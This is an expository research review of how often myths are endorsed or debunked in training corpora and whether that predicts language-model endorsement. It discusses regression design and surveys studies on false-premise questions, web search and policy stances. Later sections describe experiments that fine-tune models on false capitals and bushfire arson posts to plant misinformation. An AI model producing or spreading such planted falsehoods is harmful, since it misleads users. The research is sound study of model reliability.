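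The rate also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. GPT-2 generally affirmed more conspiracy theories at lower temperatures, which make the most probable tokens even more likely to be picked. The rate fell slightly when the model always picked the single most probable token.

Sampling temperature affects how closely a model's answers match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a model gives "ten" a probability of 0.6 and "all" a probability of 0.4 as the next word. At a temperature of 1, it writes "ten" 60% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, which raises the figure to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At zero, it always writes "ten". A test of whether the model matches those frequencies should therefore use a temperature of 1 and many samples, or calculate the probabilities directly.

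Levy and colleagues had no access to GPT-2's training data, so they used Google results as a rough substitute for counting. They had the model complete "The conspiracy theory is that" thousands of times, searched Google for each completion, and measured how closely the wording matched the first page of results. At lower temperatures, the theories the model gave the highest probability matched the search results best. The correlation was much weaker at a temperature of 1. This suggests that the model had learned theories that circulate on the web, but it was prompted for a conspiracy theory, so producing one isn't a sign of endorsement. A page that debunks a theory could also match the wording as closely as one that promotes it.

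They proposed training models on a much larger amount of accurate text than conspiracy text about each topic. This would lower the stance balance, but they did not test whether it works.

### Questions that take the myth for granted

Someone who believes a myth may never ask whether it is true. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) introduces EchoMist, a benchmark of questions that assume a false claim, such as how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation. The 216 false claims come from real conversations with chatbots and from social media posts. Some are popular myths, such as the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive, and others are recent rumours.

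The researchers first tested the models' factual accuracy. Each false claim had a true counterpart, and the models had to label each claim "true", "false" or "I don't know". The researchers asked both "Is this true?" and "Is this false?" and shuffled the options, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing or always picking the first answer. Llama 3.1 70B was right 81.8% of the time.

The models then answered questions that assumed the false claims were true. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each response from 1 (failed to recognise the false claim) to 5 (corrected it fully and accurately). On a sample of 70 queries, its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of two human raters' scores. Llama 3.1 70B received a score of 1 for 57% of its responses, GPT-4 for 37.3%, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, for 25.8%.

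The 81.8% and 57% figures measure different things. The first covers true claims as well as false ones. The second includes responses that reinforced the false claim and responses that ignored it and turned to another part of the request. The researchers also cut most models' responses off after 256 tokens, so they may have missed some late corrections. Even so, a model can go along with a claim that it would reject if asked about it directly.

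Whether a model endorses a myth also depends on how the question introduces the claim. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each claim as a direct question, a stated premise, an unstated assumption, a personal story and an argument with supporting context. The models did worst on unstated assumptions, passing on the misinformation in about 60% of their responses.

A comparison of two models shows why these questions are a poor measure of what pretraining taught a model. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1's chat version start from the same pretrained model, but Tulu 3's post-training included questions with false premises. Tulu 3 identified and corrected false claims over 12% more often than Llama 3.1's chat version. Because the two share a pretraining corpus, *E* and *D* are the same for both, and only post-training can explain the difference.

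Most models received the lowest score on more than 70% of the questions about claims that first circulated in 2025, mostly after the models' training data ended. A model can therefore appear to strongly endorse a claim that is hardly mentioned in the corpus, simply because it accepts whatever the user assumes. A researcher could measure this effect by inventing false claims that appear nowhere in the corpus, asking questions that presuppose them, and comparing the results with those for real myths. Questions with true premises are also necessary, because a model that disputes every premise would otherwise look ideal. Guo and colleagues used such questions when they tested ways to make models more alert to misinformation.

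What a model learned in pretraining may still affect how it answers questions that assume a claim is true. For three models, Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over "true", "false" and "I don't know". The more uncertain a model was about a claim, the worse it handled questions that assumed it, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. A graded score on the direct question therefore predicts some of the failures that a yes-or-no score misses.

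### Turning off web search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on the pages they find as well as on their training. Counting how often a myth appears in the training corpus can't account for the effect of those pages.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots connected to search engines: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used 13 prompts based on false claims from the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin sites whose pages DFRLab had counted in Common Crawl. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses.

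Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow prompts about details mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because of data voids (topics with few reliable sources), not because Russian propagandists had successfully planted text for models to learn from.

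The explanation fits the citations, since a search for an obscure claim will mostly find the sites that promote it. But because search was on, the study can't show what, if anything, the models had learned from Pravda pages in training. A search that found a fact-check could lead a model to reject a claim it had read many times in training, and a search that found only propaganda could lead it to accept a claim it had never read.

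Koopman and Zuccon showed how much a single passage can change a model's answers. They placed a passage in the prompt before asking about each myth. In one condition, the passage was the top search result from a general collection of web text. In the others, a model wrote the passage to refute or support the myth.

| Model | Endorsed, no passage | Search result | Refuting passage | Supporting passage |
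|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 20% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 8% | 41% |

The search results usually lowered endorsement a little. The supporting passages raised it a great deal in three of the models, although the models' training data hadn't changed. The passages barely affected Llama 4's endorsement.

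To measure what a model learned in training, researchers should test it without access to search and with a prompt that doesn't argue for or against the myth. The simplest way is to run an open model on their own computers, which also gives them the probabilities needed for graded scores.

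## Testing whether the counts predict endorsement

With *E*, *D* and an endorsement score for each myth, a researcher can use regression to estimate how strongly each count is related to the score. The four hypotheses predict different results.

### A regression on both counts

Let *p* be a model's endorsement of a myth on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the test that compares two completions. The regression is

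log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* log(1 + *E*) + *γ* log(1 + *D*) + error.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours the myth. The right-hand side uses logarithms because the counts range from a few to hundreds of thousands, and the ten-thousandth mention probably matters much less than the tenth. Adding 1 keeps myths with a count of zero in the sample, since zero has no logarithm.

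The coefficient *β* measures how endorsement changes with the number of endorsing mentions when the number of debunking mentions stays the same. If *β* is 0.5, doubling *E* multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 1.4, which would raise endorsement from 20% to 26%. The coefficient *γ* measures how endorsement changes with the number of debunking mentions when the number of endorsing mentions stays the same. Their sum, *β* + *γ*, measures how endorsement changes when both counts grow by the same factor, so that the myth is mentioned more often but the ratio of endorsing to debunking mentions doesn't change.

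| Hypothesis | *β* | *γ* | *β* + *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mentions matter | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Only endorsing mentions matter | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| The stance balance matters | Positive | Negative, same size as *β* | Zero |
| The counts matter little | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

If a model matched the frequencies exactly, its odds would be *E*/*D*, so *β* would be 1 and *γ* would be −1. If each debunking had a weight of *w*, the odds would be *E*/(*wD*), so the slopes would stay the same and *α* would be −log *w*. A regression could estimate *w* in principle, but *α* also includes anything else that affects all myths equally, such as a model's tendency to answer "True".

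Real estimates may fall between the rows. If *β* were 0.6 and *γ* were −0.2, debunkings in the data would reduce the model's endorsement, but by less than endorsements in the data increase it. The last row is the hardest to establish, because an estimate near zero supports it only if the margin of error is small.

### When *E* and *D* rise together

People write fact-checks about claims that other people repeat, so a myth with many endorsements probably has many debunkings too. Interest in the subject also raises both counts. If the counts are strongly correlated, a regression has trouble telling their effects apart, a problem that statisticians call collinearity. The standard error of *γ* is

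*σ* / (*s* √(*n* − 1)) × 1 / √(1 − *r*²),

where *n* is the number of myths, *r* is the correlation between the two logged counts, *s* is the standard deviation of log(1 + *D*), and *σ* measures how far the scores typically fall from the regression's predictions. The table shows what this means for 50 myths, with invented values of 1.5 for *s* and 2 for *σ*. It assumes that the true *γ* is −0.5 and centres each interval on that value.

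| Correlation between the logged counts | Standard error of *γ* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | −0.88 to −0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | −1.04 to +0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | −1.38 to +0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | −1.73 to +0.73 |

When the counts have a correlation of 0.90, the interval for the effect of debunkings includes zero, so the result is consistent with debunkings either reducing endorsement or having no effect. The study would need about 260 myths to be as precise as a study of 50 myths with uncorrelated counts.

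The errors in the two estimates also tend to go in opposite directions, so a sample that makes *β* too high will usually make *γ* too low. Even if neither count matters, chance can therefore produce one positive and one negative coefficient, the same pattern that the stance-balance hypothesis predicts.

The sum *β* + *γ* is much easier to estimate. With a correlation of 0.90 and equal spread in the two logged counts, its standard error is about 0.20. Fifty myths might therefore be enough to test whether models endorse better-known myths more when the balance is the same, even if they are too few to isolate the effect of debunkings.

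The best remedy is to test the model on myths with an unusually high or low ratio of endorsements to debunkings, which a researcher could find by counting mentions of several hundred myths. Choosing myths by their counts doesn't bias the coefficients, but choosing them by a model's answers can, which is another reason to be careful with TruthfulQA.

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between *E* and *D* for popular myths. The nearest figures come from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which counts documents for and against eight policies. The correlation between the logarithms of those two counts is 0.04 in RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, and −0.06 in the Pile. But eight policies are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation. Policies also differ from myths because neither side of a policy debate exists mainly to correct the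 other.

### Testing on held-out myths

A regression will seem to explain some of the variation in the scores even if the counts are irrelevant. With 50 myths, two irrelevant predictors explain about 4% of it on average, and six explain about 12%. A better test is whether the regression can predict scores for myths that weren't used to fit it.

For example, a researcher could divide the 50 myths into five groups of ten, estimate the coefficients from 40 myths, predict the scores of the other ten, and repeat this for each group. The usual measure of success is

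1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average),

where the average comes from the 40 myths used for the estimates. A perfect regression scores 1. One that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

This test can also compare the hypotheses directly, because each of the first three gives a single predictor: log(1 + *E* + *D*), log(1 + *E*) or log((1 + *E*)/(1 + *D*)). Under the fourth, none of these should do much better than the average. Collinearity is still a problem. If the two counts rise together, the first two predictors are almost the same, and the third varies so little between myths that it may predict poorly even if its hypothesis is right.

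Related myths should stay in the same group. The ten-percent myth and the myth that people are left-brained or right-brained probably appear on many of the same pages, so fitting the regression on one makes the other easier to predict. The researcher should also choose the width of the text window and any weight for debunkings without looking at the held-out scores.

### Policy stances in three model families

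*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026) is the closest existing test of the stance-balance hypothesis. It compares three families of open models with their training data: Pythia with the Pile, Falcon2 with RefinedWeb, and OLMo 3 with data from two pretraining stages (Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3) and two post-training stages.

The researchers analysed about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset, drawn at random except for the preference data, which they processed in full. Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. GPT-5.4 mini then classified documents as supporting, opposing or neutral towards each of eight policies. Its F1 score was 0.81 on 200 documents labelled by two people. Agreement between the two people averaged a kappa of about 0.65, ranging from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy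 to 0.89 for environmental protection.

They calculated a stance for each policy as (support − oppose)/(support + oppose), which is the same formula as *S*. These are the counts for RefinedWeb:

| Policy | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
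| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a week". They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negation and a reversed version, so a model that agreed with everything it read would not appear to have a strong stance. They combined these wordings with 12 sets of instructions and had each model answer every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement.

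The headline result is a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the data and those of the models. This is the average of seven correlations, each calculated across the eight policies:

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
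| OLMo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Five of the seven pairs involve OLMo 3, so the average gives that family most of the weight. Averaging within each family first gives 0.82. The intervals are also wide; with eight policies, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation for Pythia isn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the number of invalid answers it gave.

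The study also can't show that each model follows its own corpus, because the corpora are so similar. Stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so counts from the Pile would predict Falcon2's stances almost as well as counts from its own training data. Anything that gives the whole English-language web the same political leaning could produce the same match between models and corpora.

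The results count against the hypothesis that Falcon2 simply favours whatever people discuss most, at least for policies. In RefinedWeb, the log of the total number of supporting and opposing documents has a correlation of only 0.14 with the stance, so a model that favoured the most discussed policies could hardly have matched the stances as closely as Falcon2 did. But the log of the number of supporting documents alone has a correlation of 0.72 with the stance, so a model that ignored opposing documents could also have matched the stances quite well.

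How far this applies to myths is uncertain. People can reasonably disagree about how much a state should spend on welfare, and other knowledge doesn't settle the question. But a false claim about the brain conflicts with textbook and medical descriptions of neurons, strokes and brain scans, even when those descriptions never mention the myth. A model could use that text to reject the myth, and neither *E* nor *D* would count the text.

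A debunking nearly always repeats the myth, but people can oppose a policy without repeating the case for it. An opponent of a welfare programme, for example, can argue for lower taxes. If repeating a myth makes a model more likely to give the false answer, that effect would be much weaker in a study of policies.

The sampling method would also need to change. Random samples work for broad policies, which come up in thousands of the sampled documents. But a myth mentioned in 10,000 documents in the deduplicated Pile would appear only about a dozen times in the researchers' sample, so a study of myths has to search the corpus for them.

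### Asking a model how common a claim is

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, tested whether models are less likely to call a claim false if they estimate that people say it often. They started with false claims about climate change and kept only those that a model correctly identified as false. They then reworded each claim in six ways that made it less certain, such as adding "may", turning it into a question or beginning it with "It is believed". The three models were a small version of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.

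The models no longer called the claim false in about a quarter of cases. The researchers also asked each model to estimate, from 1 to 100, how frequently people make a statement of that type. Higher estimates predicted more "not false" verdicts:

| Model | Change in odds for each extra point | Change in odds for ten extra points | Pseudo-*R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 1.071 | × 1.99 | 0.195 |
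| Llama 3 | × 1.025 | × 1.28 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | × 1.049 | × 1.61 | 0.037 |

Pseudo-*R*² is a rough measure of how much better the regression fits when it includes the estimate. For two of the three models, the improvement was very small.

The wording of the claims could explain part of the relation. Openings such as "It is believed" led to a "not false" verdict about half the time, which is reasonable because it may be true that people believe a false claim. The same openings could raise the model's estimate of how often people say such things. The regression would then show a link between frequency and verdict even if frequency had no effect. Comparing claims within each type of wording would remove this problem.

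Van de Sande and colleagues didn't count anything in a corpus. A model's estimate of how often a claim appears might reflect how often it saw the claim in training, or how plausible the claim sounds. Researchers could check this by comparing an open model's estimates with the actual number of mentions in its training data. If the estimates were accurate, they could serve as a rough substitute for counts in models whose training data are secret.

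### Human belief

Other factors could create a relation between the counts and endorsement, or hide one. Some differ between myths, such as how many people believe a myth and what kinds of sources mention it. Others, such as model size, are the same for every myth a model is tested on, so they can't by themselves explain why it endorses one myth and not another. But they can change how strongly the counts are related to its answers.

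Human belief is an obvious rival to the counts as a predictor, because people who believe a myth write endorsements of it. If many people find a myth plausible, a model may endorse it for reasons unrelated to how often it appears in the pretraining data. People who rate a model's answers during post-training may also prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared human opinion and training data as predictors of what models say about 32 US Supreme Court cases. A survey had asked at least 1,500 people about each case. To measure the stance of the training data, the researchers searched five corpora for keywords such as "lethal injection" and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. On a sample of 80 documents, Llama's ratings correlated at 0.68 with human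 ratings.

The answers of two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57, but did not correlate significantly with public opinion as measured by a survey. Because both correlations use the same model answers and the two predictors may be related, the researchers compared them with the Williams test, which allows for this. For both versions, the correlation with Dolma was significantly stronger than the correlation with public opinion.

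The results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with the opinions of Democrats, and the test couldn't distinguish between the two correlations. GPT-4o also matched the open corpora better than it matched people, even though its training data are secret. As in the study of policies, this suggests that the corpora are too similar to show whether a model follows its own training data.

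For myths, a researcher can add a measure of human belief to the regression. In *Myths in psychology*, Rodríguez-Prada, Orgaz and Cubillas (2022) asked 916 psychology students in Spain to rate 74 statements from Lilienfeld's book on a scale from 1 ("completely sure it is false") to 5 ("completely sure it is true"). They published their data. The average rating was 2.62, but the myth that students learn best when teaching matches their "learning style" averaged 4.22, and the belief that some people have true photographic memories averaged 4.07.

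Those scores may not reflect the beliefs of people who write English-language web pages. The wording of the statements could also have affected the scores. Four of the six highest scores came from statements where disagreeing counted as believing the myth, such as "Individuals commonly DON'T repress the memories of traumatic experiences". Some students may have missed the negation.

*What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) surveyed a representative sample of the US population by telephone. Of the respondents, 83% agreed that people with amnesia can't remember who they are, 63% that memory works like a video camera, and 37% that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant. The survey is a better measure of what the general public believes, but it covers only a few claims about memory.

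If *β* and *γ* shrank towards zero once the regression included belief, the myth's frequency in the pretraining data could still matter. Human beliefs can reach a base model only through text, so if they predict its answers better than *E* and *D* do, the counts may have missed many endorsements, such as adverts that take the myth for granted. The other likely explanation is the myth's plausibility. To tell these apart, the researcher could improve the search and see whether the counts then predict the answers better.

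### Sources and register

A forum post and a newspaper article each add one to a count, but a model may not learn equally from them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this by inventing 1,000 people and giving each of them two biographies that disagreed on birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They wrote the two biographies in different styles, with five texts for each, and trained Llama 2 7B further on all of them. They then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

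The model preferred facts in newspaper style to those in novel style 63.9% of the time, and to those in social media style 60.7% of the time. It preferred correctly spelled texts to misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. If only the number of texts mattered, each of these figures would be about 50%. The size of the preference depended heavily on the type of fact. The model preferred newspaper style to novel style 80.1% of the time for birth dates, but only 55.0% of the time for employers.

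The preference was about as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so matching the style of the test doesn't fully explain it. The preference also grew with model size in the Pythia family.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour styles that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed the conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added unattributed texts that mostly agreed with one group. The model then also favoured that group's facts about other people. When both groups had equal support, it had almost no preference.

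Making nine out of ten supporting texts agree with the novels also reversed the preference for newspapers over novels. So the preference seems to depend on frequency too, but on how often a type of source agrees with other text, not how often it repeats a particular claim.

This could matter a great deal for myths, because a debunking may have more influence than an endorsement if debunkings come mainly from newspapers and encyclopedias and endorsements mainly from forums. A regression across myths might then attribute to the stance balance an effect that comes partly from source quality. However, these experiments used invented people and additional training on a small dataset. The preferences were also modest, whereas the ratio of endorsements to debunkings could differ between real myths by a factor of a hundred.

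The most thorough control would count formal and informal endorsements and debunkings separately, but that gives four predictors, which is a lot for 50 myths. A simpler option is to add one variable, the share of debunkings that come from formal sources minus the share of endorsements that do, and test whether it improves predictions for held-out myths.

### Personas

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) goes further, proposing that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful sources. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, write in a similar style and agree on many facts. A model could learn these shared features as a "persona", infer from a prompt which persona is likely to be writing, and answer accordingly. Its answer to a question about one myth would then depend partly on text about other subjects.

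Some of their evidence comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity as it processed questions from TruthfulQA. The best classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 0.65, before the model began writing it. This fits the persona hypothesis, but the classifier could also be detecting that some questions sound like the start of a conspiracy theory or are harder.

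They also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers according to human judges:

| Additional training | Other TruthfulQA questions | Misconceptions from BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2 | 45.3 |

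The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. Part of it may have been a habit of answering "No", which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct in TruthfulQA. BIG-bench, a separate collection of tests, provides a check on this. There, training on true answers raised the score by only about five points, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers clearly lowered it.

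An experiment with small models gives more direct evidence about training data. The researchers invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and agents that used one meaning or the other. In one dataset, some agents were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none. In another, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, so there was no consistently truthful group. The researchers tested the models on pairings of agent and operator that did not appear in training. Only models trained on the first dataset reliably predicted that a truthful agent would use the true meaning.

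If real models work this way, *E* and *D* can't fully predict endorsement, because the answer also depends on the persona that the prompt suggests. But if every myth appears in the same kind of prompt, the persona should be roughly the same each time, and differences in the counts could still explain why the model endorses some myths more than others. A study could test whether personas matter by using two styles of prompt and counting mentions by source. If they do, counts from forums should predict endorsement better after a forum-style prompt, and counts from reference works should predict it better after an encyclopedic one. If neither set of counts predicts better after the matching style of prompt, personas probably have little to do with the differences between myths.

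The experiment with small models is only a limited guide to web text. Each equation began with a label for the agent, whereas a model reading a web page has to infer who wrote it. Both answers were also about equally easy to compute, but a myth may be much simpler than the truth.

### Filtering, model size and post-training

If filtering removes more endorsements of a myth than debunkings, counts from the raw web will overstate how much the training data favours the myth. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that the four pretraining datasets had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though their developers had selected the text differently. The stances differed in strength on some issues, such as foreign policy, but not in direction.

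So filtering may have little effect on which myths have the highest stance balance. This evidence is indirect, though, because quality filters aren't designed to remove either side of a policy debate but might well remove low-quality pages that spread health myths. Counting mentions in the exact text used for training would solve this problem. Comparing those counts with counts from the unfiltered text would also show whether filtering changes the order of the myths.

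Model size can change the answers even when the training text is identical. The early finding was that larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA, but Joshi and colleagues cite a follow-up in which truthfulness first fell with size and then rose. The counts alone can't explain this reversal, because *E* and *D* stay the same when a larger model is trained on the same corpus.

The counts could explain differences between myths at each model size. To test this, a researcher could run the regression separately for each of the Pythia models, which share a corpus, and compare the coefficients. If larger models match frequencies more closely, *β* should move towards 1 and *γ* towards −1. If larger models' answers instead depend more on the type of source, simple counts should become worse predictors as size increases.

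Post-training is the hardest of these causes to rule out, because a small amount of it can have a large effect. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions, it became about as truthful as when they trained it on four-fifths. A few hundred examples could therefore change a model's answers about myths that appear thousands of times in its pretraining data.

The political studies suggest that the relation with pretraining data remains after post-training, but their findings differ on the influence of the post-training data. Before any post-training, OLMo 3's stances had a correlation of about 0.9 with its pretraining data. Its fine-tuning data leaned in the same direction but were more one-sided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 in its pretraining data, so the two influences are difficult to separate. Xu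 and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between models' views on court cases and their post-training data.

Running the regression on both a base model and its post-trained version would show how post-training changes the coefficients. If post-training reduces the odds of endorsing every myth by the same factor, only *α* will fall, and the counts will predict the differences between myths as well as before. But developers probably pay most attention to famous myths, which also have the most debunkings. Post-training would then reduce endorsement most where *D* is highest and make *γ* negative, even if the debunkings in the pretraining data had no effect. A negative *γ* in a chat model is therefore weak evidence for the stance-balance hypothesis unless *γ* is also negative in the base model.

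## Training experiments that change the number of mentions

A regression compares different myths, which always differ in more than how often they are mentioned. A training experiment avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same myth. If the models start out identical and their training texts differ only in how many passages mention the myth, any difference in their answers must come from those passages or from chance. Kandpal and colleagues applied this logic to true facts, but they retrained a model after deleting mentions instead of adding them.

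The comparison is only fair if both models get the same amount of extra training, because extra training changes a model whatever the text contains. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on false statements about capital cities. Its score on MMLU, the exam-style test, fell by 4.39 percentage points. But a copy trained on true statements lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. Without that copy, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the false statements.

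### False capitals

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and varied the number of these statements for two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text contained 465 true statements about each country's capital. For 11 countries at a time, they added 500 or 1,000 false statements, or the same number of true ones for the control models. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and the false capital.

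With 500 false statements, both models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, they preferred it in every case. This is roughly what we would expect if true and false statements compete, since the 500 false statements and 465 true ones are nearly equal in number. The probabilities also fit this explanation. Before the false training, the smaller model's log-probability per token was 16 to 18 points lower for the false capital than for the true one. After 500 false statements, the gap had almost disappeared. If the model matched the frequencies exactly, the difference would be log(500/465), or 0.07, for a single-token capital.

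However, the number of true statements stayed the same, so adding false ones raised both their number and their proportion. The result therefore doesn't show that the proportion matters rather than the number. The true statements also weren't debunkings, because they named the right capital without mentioning the wrong one.

The false statements overrode whatever the models had learned about these capitals in pretraining, which suggests that recent text can have a much larger effect than older text. But the false statements made up about 21% of the training tokens at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one, and the models went through the text three times. No real myth makes up nearly that large a share of a corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how many mentions a myth would need in pretraining.

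### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether models use a false capital when a task depends on it. Their game has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model can't see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed program picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer can't change an otherwise correct result.

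The researchers trained eight models, each on 1,000 false statements per country. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases on average. In the game, models trained on false statements chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than matched models trained on true statements.

Part of this gap comes from the game's rules, under which the false capital can beat the true one only if several answers favour it. But the gap also appears on single questions. On questions that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the control models. The same number of mentions can therefore seem to have a large or small effect, depending on how the researcher tests the model.

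The direct test can also miss an effect. After 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a yes-or-no score would have shown no change in them. But that preference had nearly vanished, and those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which training on the false statements switched the model's choice from the true capital to the false one.

False training also led to wrong choices other than the false capital. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, chose the false capital 10.3 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points. The program can arrive at a third city when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

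More training on unrelated text didn't remove the false capitals. In one experiment, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries restored the right answers, but not always the decisions that relied on them. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time but won only 10.8% of their games, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same correction without the earlier false training won 88.4%. When the false statements had been added to the true ones, the models kept most of their accuracy. These corrections involved only one model, but they suggest that the order in which a model trains on the mentions is important, and a count leaves that out.

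### Real posts about the bushfires

In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. The police said 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, but only 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen model on 100 passages from these posts, on corrected versions of the passages, or on neutral text, with three copies for each kind of text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts did not mention arson. The models asserted that police had made arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false passages, 3 of 36 after the corrected passages and 1 of 36 after the neutral text.

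Training on false posts clearly made the models more likely to assert the claim, but the effect varied, with the three models asserting it in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. The results for corrected and neutral text differed by only two answers, too few to show whether the corrections had any effect. The researchers also left out the one post in their collection that rebutted the claim, so no model was trained on endorsements and rebuttals together.

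A model trained on 25 false passages asserted arrests in 6 of 12 answers, and its counterpart trained on 100 did so in 5. If this result held up, the first few dozen passages would matter far more than the rest. But it is a single comparison, and Tian and Rizoiu don't treat it as a finding about the number of passages.

Only 7 of the 15 assertions repeated the figure of 183. Others gave 13 or 133. To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the figure and the legal wording separately:

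| Figure in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving the figure 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the models clearly learned the story from the wording, whatever figure the text gave. If the ten-percent myth works the same way, a page claiming that we use only 5% of our brains could also teach a model that most of the brain is idle, and a search for "10%" would miss that page.

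### One false answer or many

The models in the capitals experiment had learned the right answers before it began, but Krestnikov's models, described earlier, were trained from scratch on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When they followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%. The shortfall below 50% has little to do with truth, because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and among solutions of equal length the figure was 49.3%.

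The preference for the truth over random errors looks much stronger on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten wrong answers, so each gets 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any one wrong answer, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

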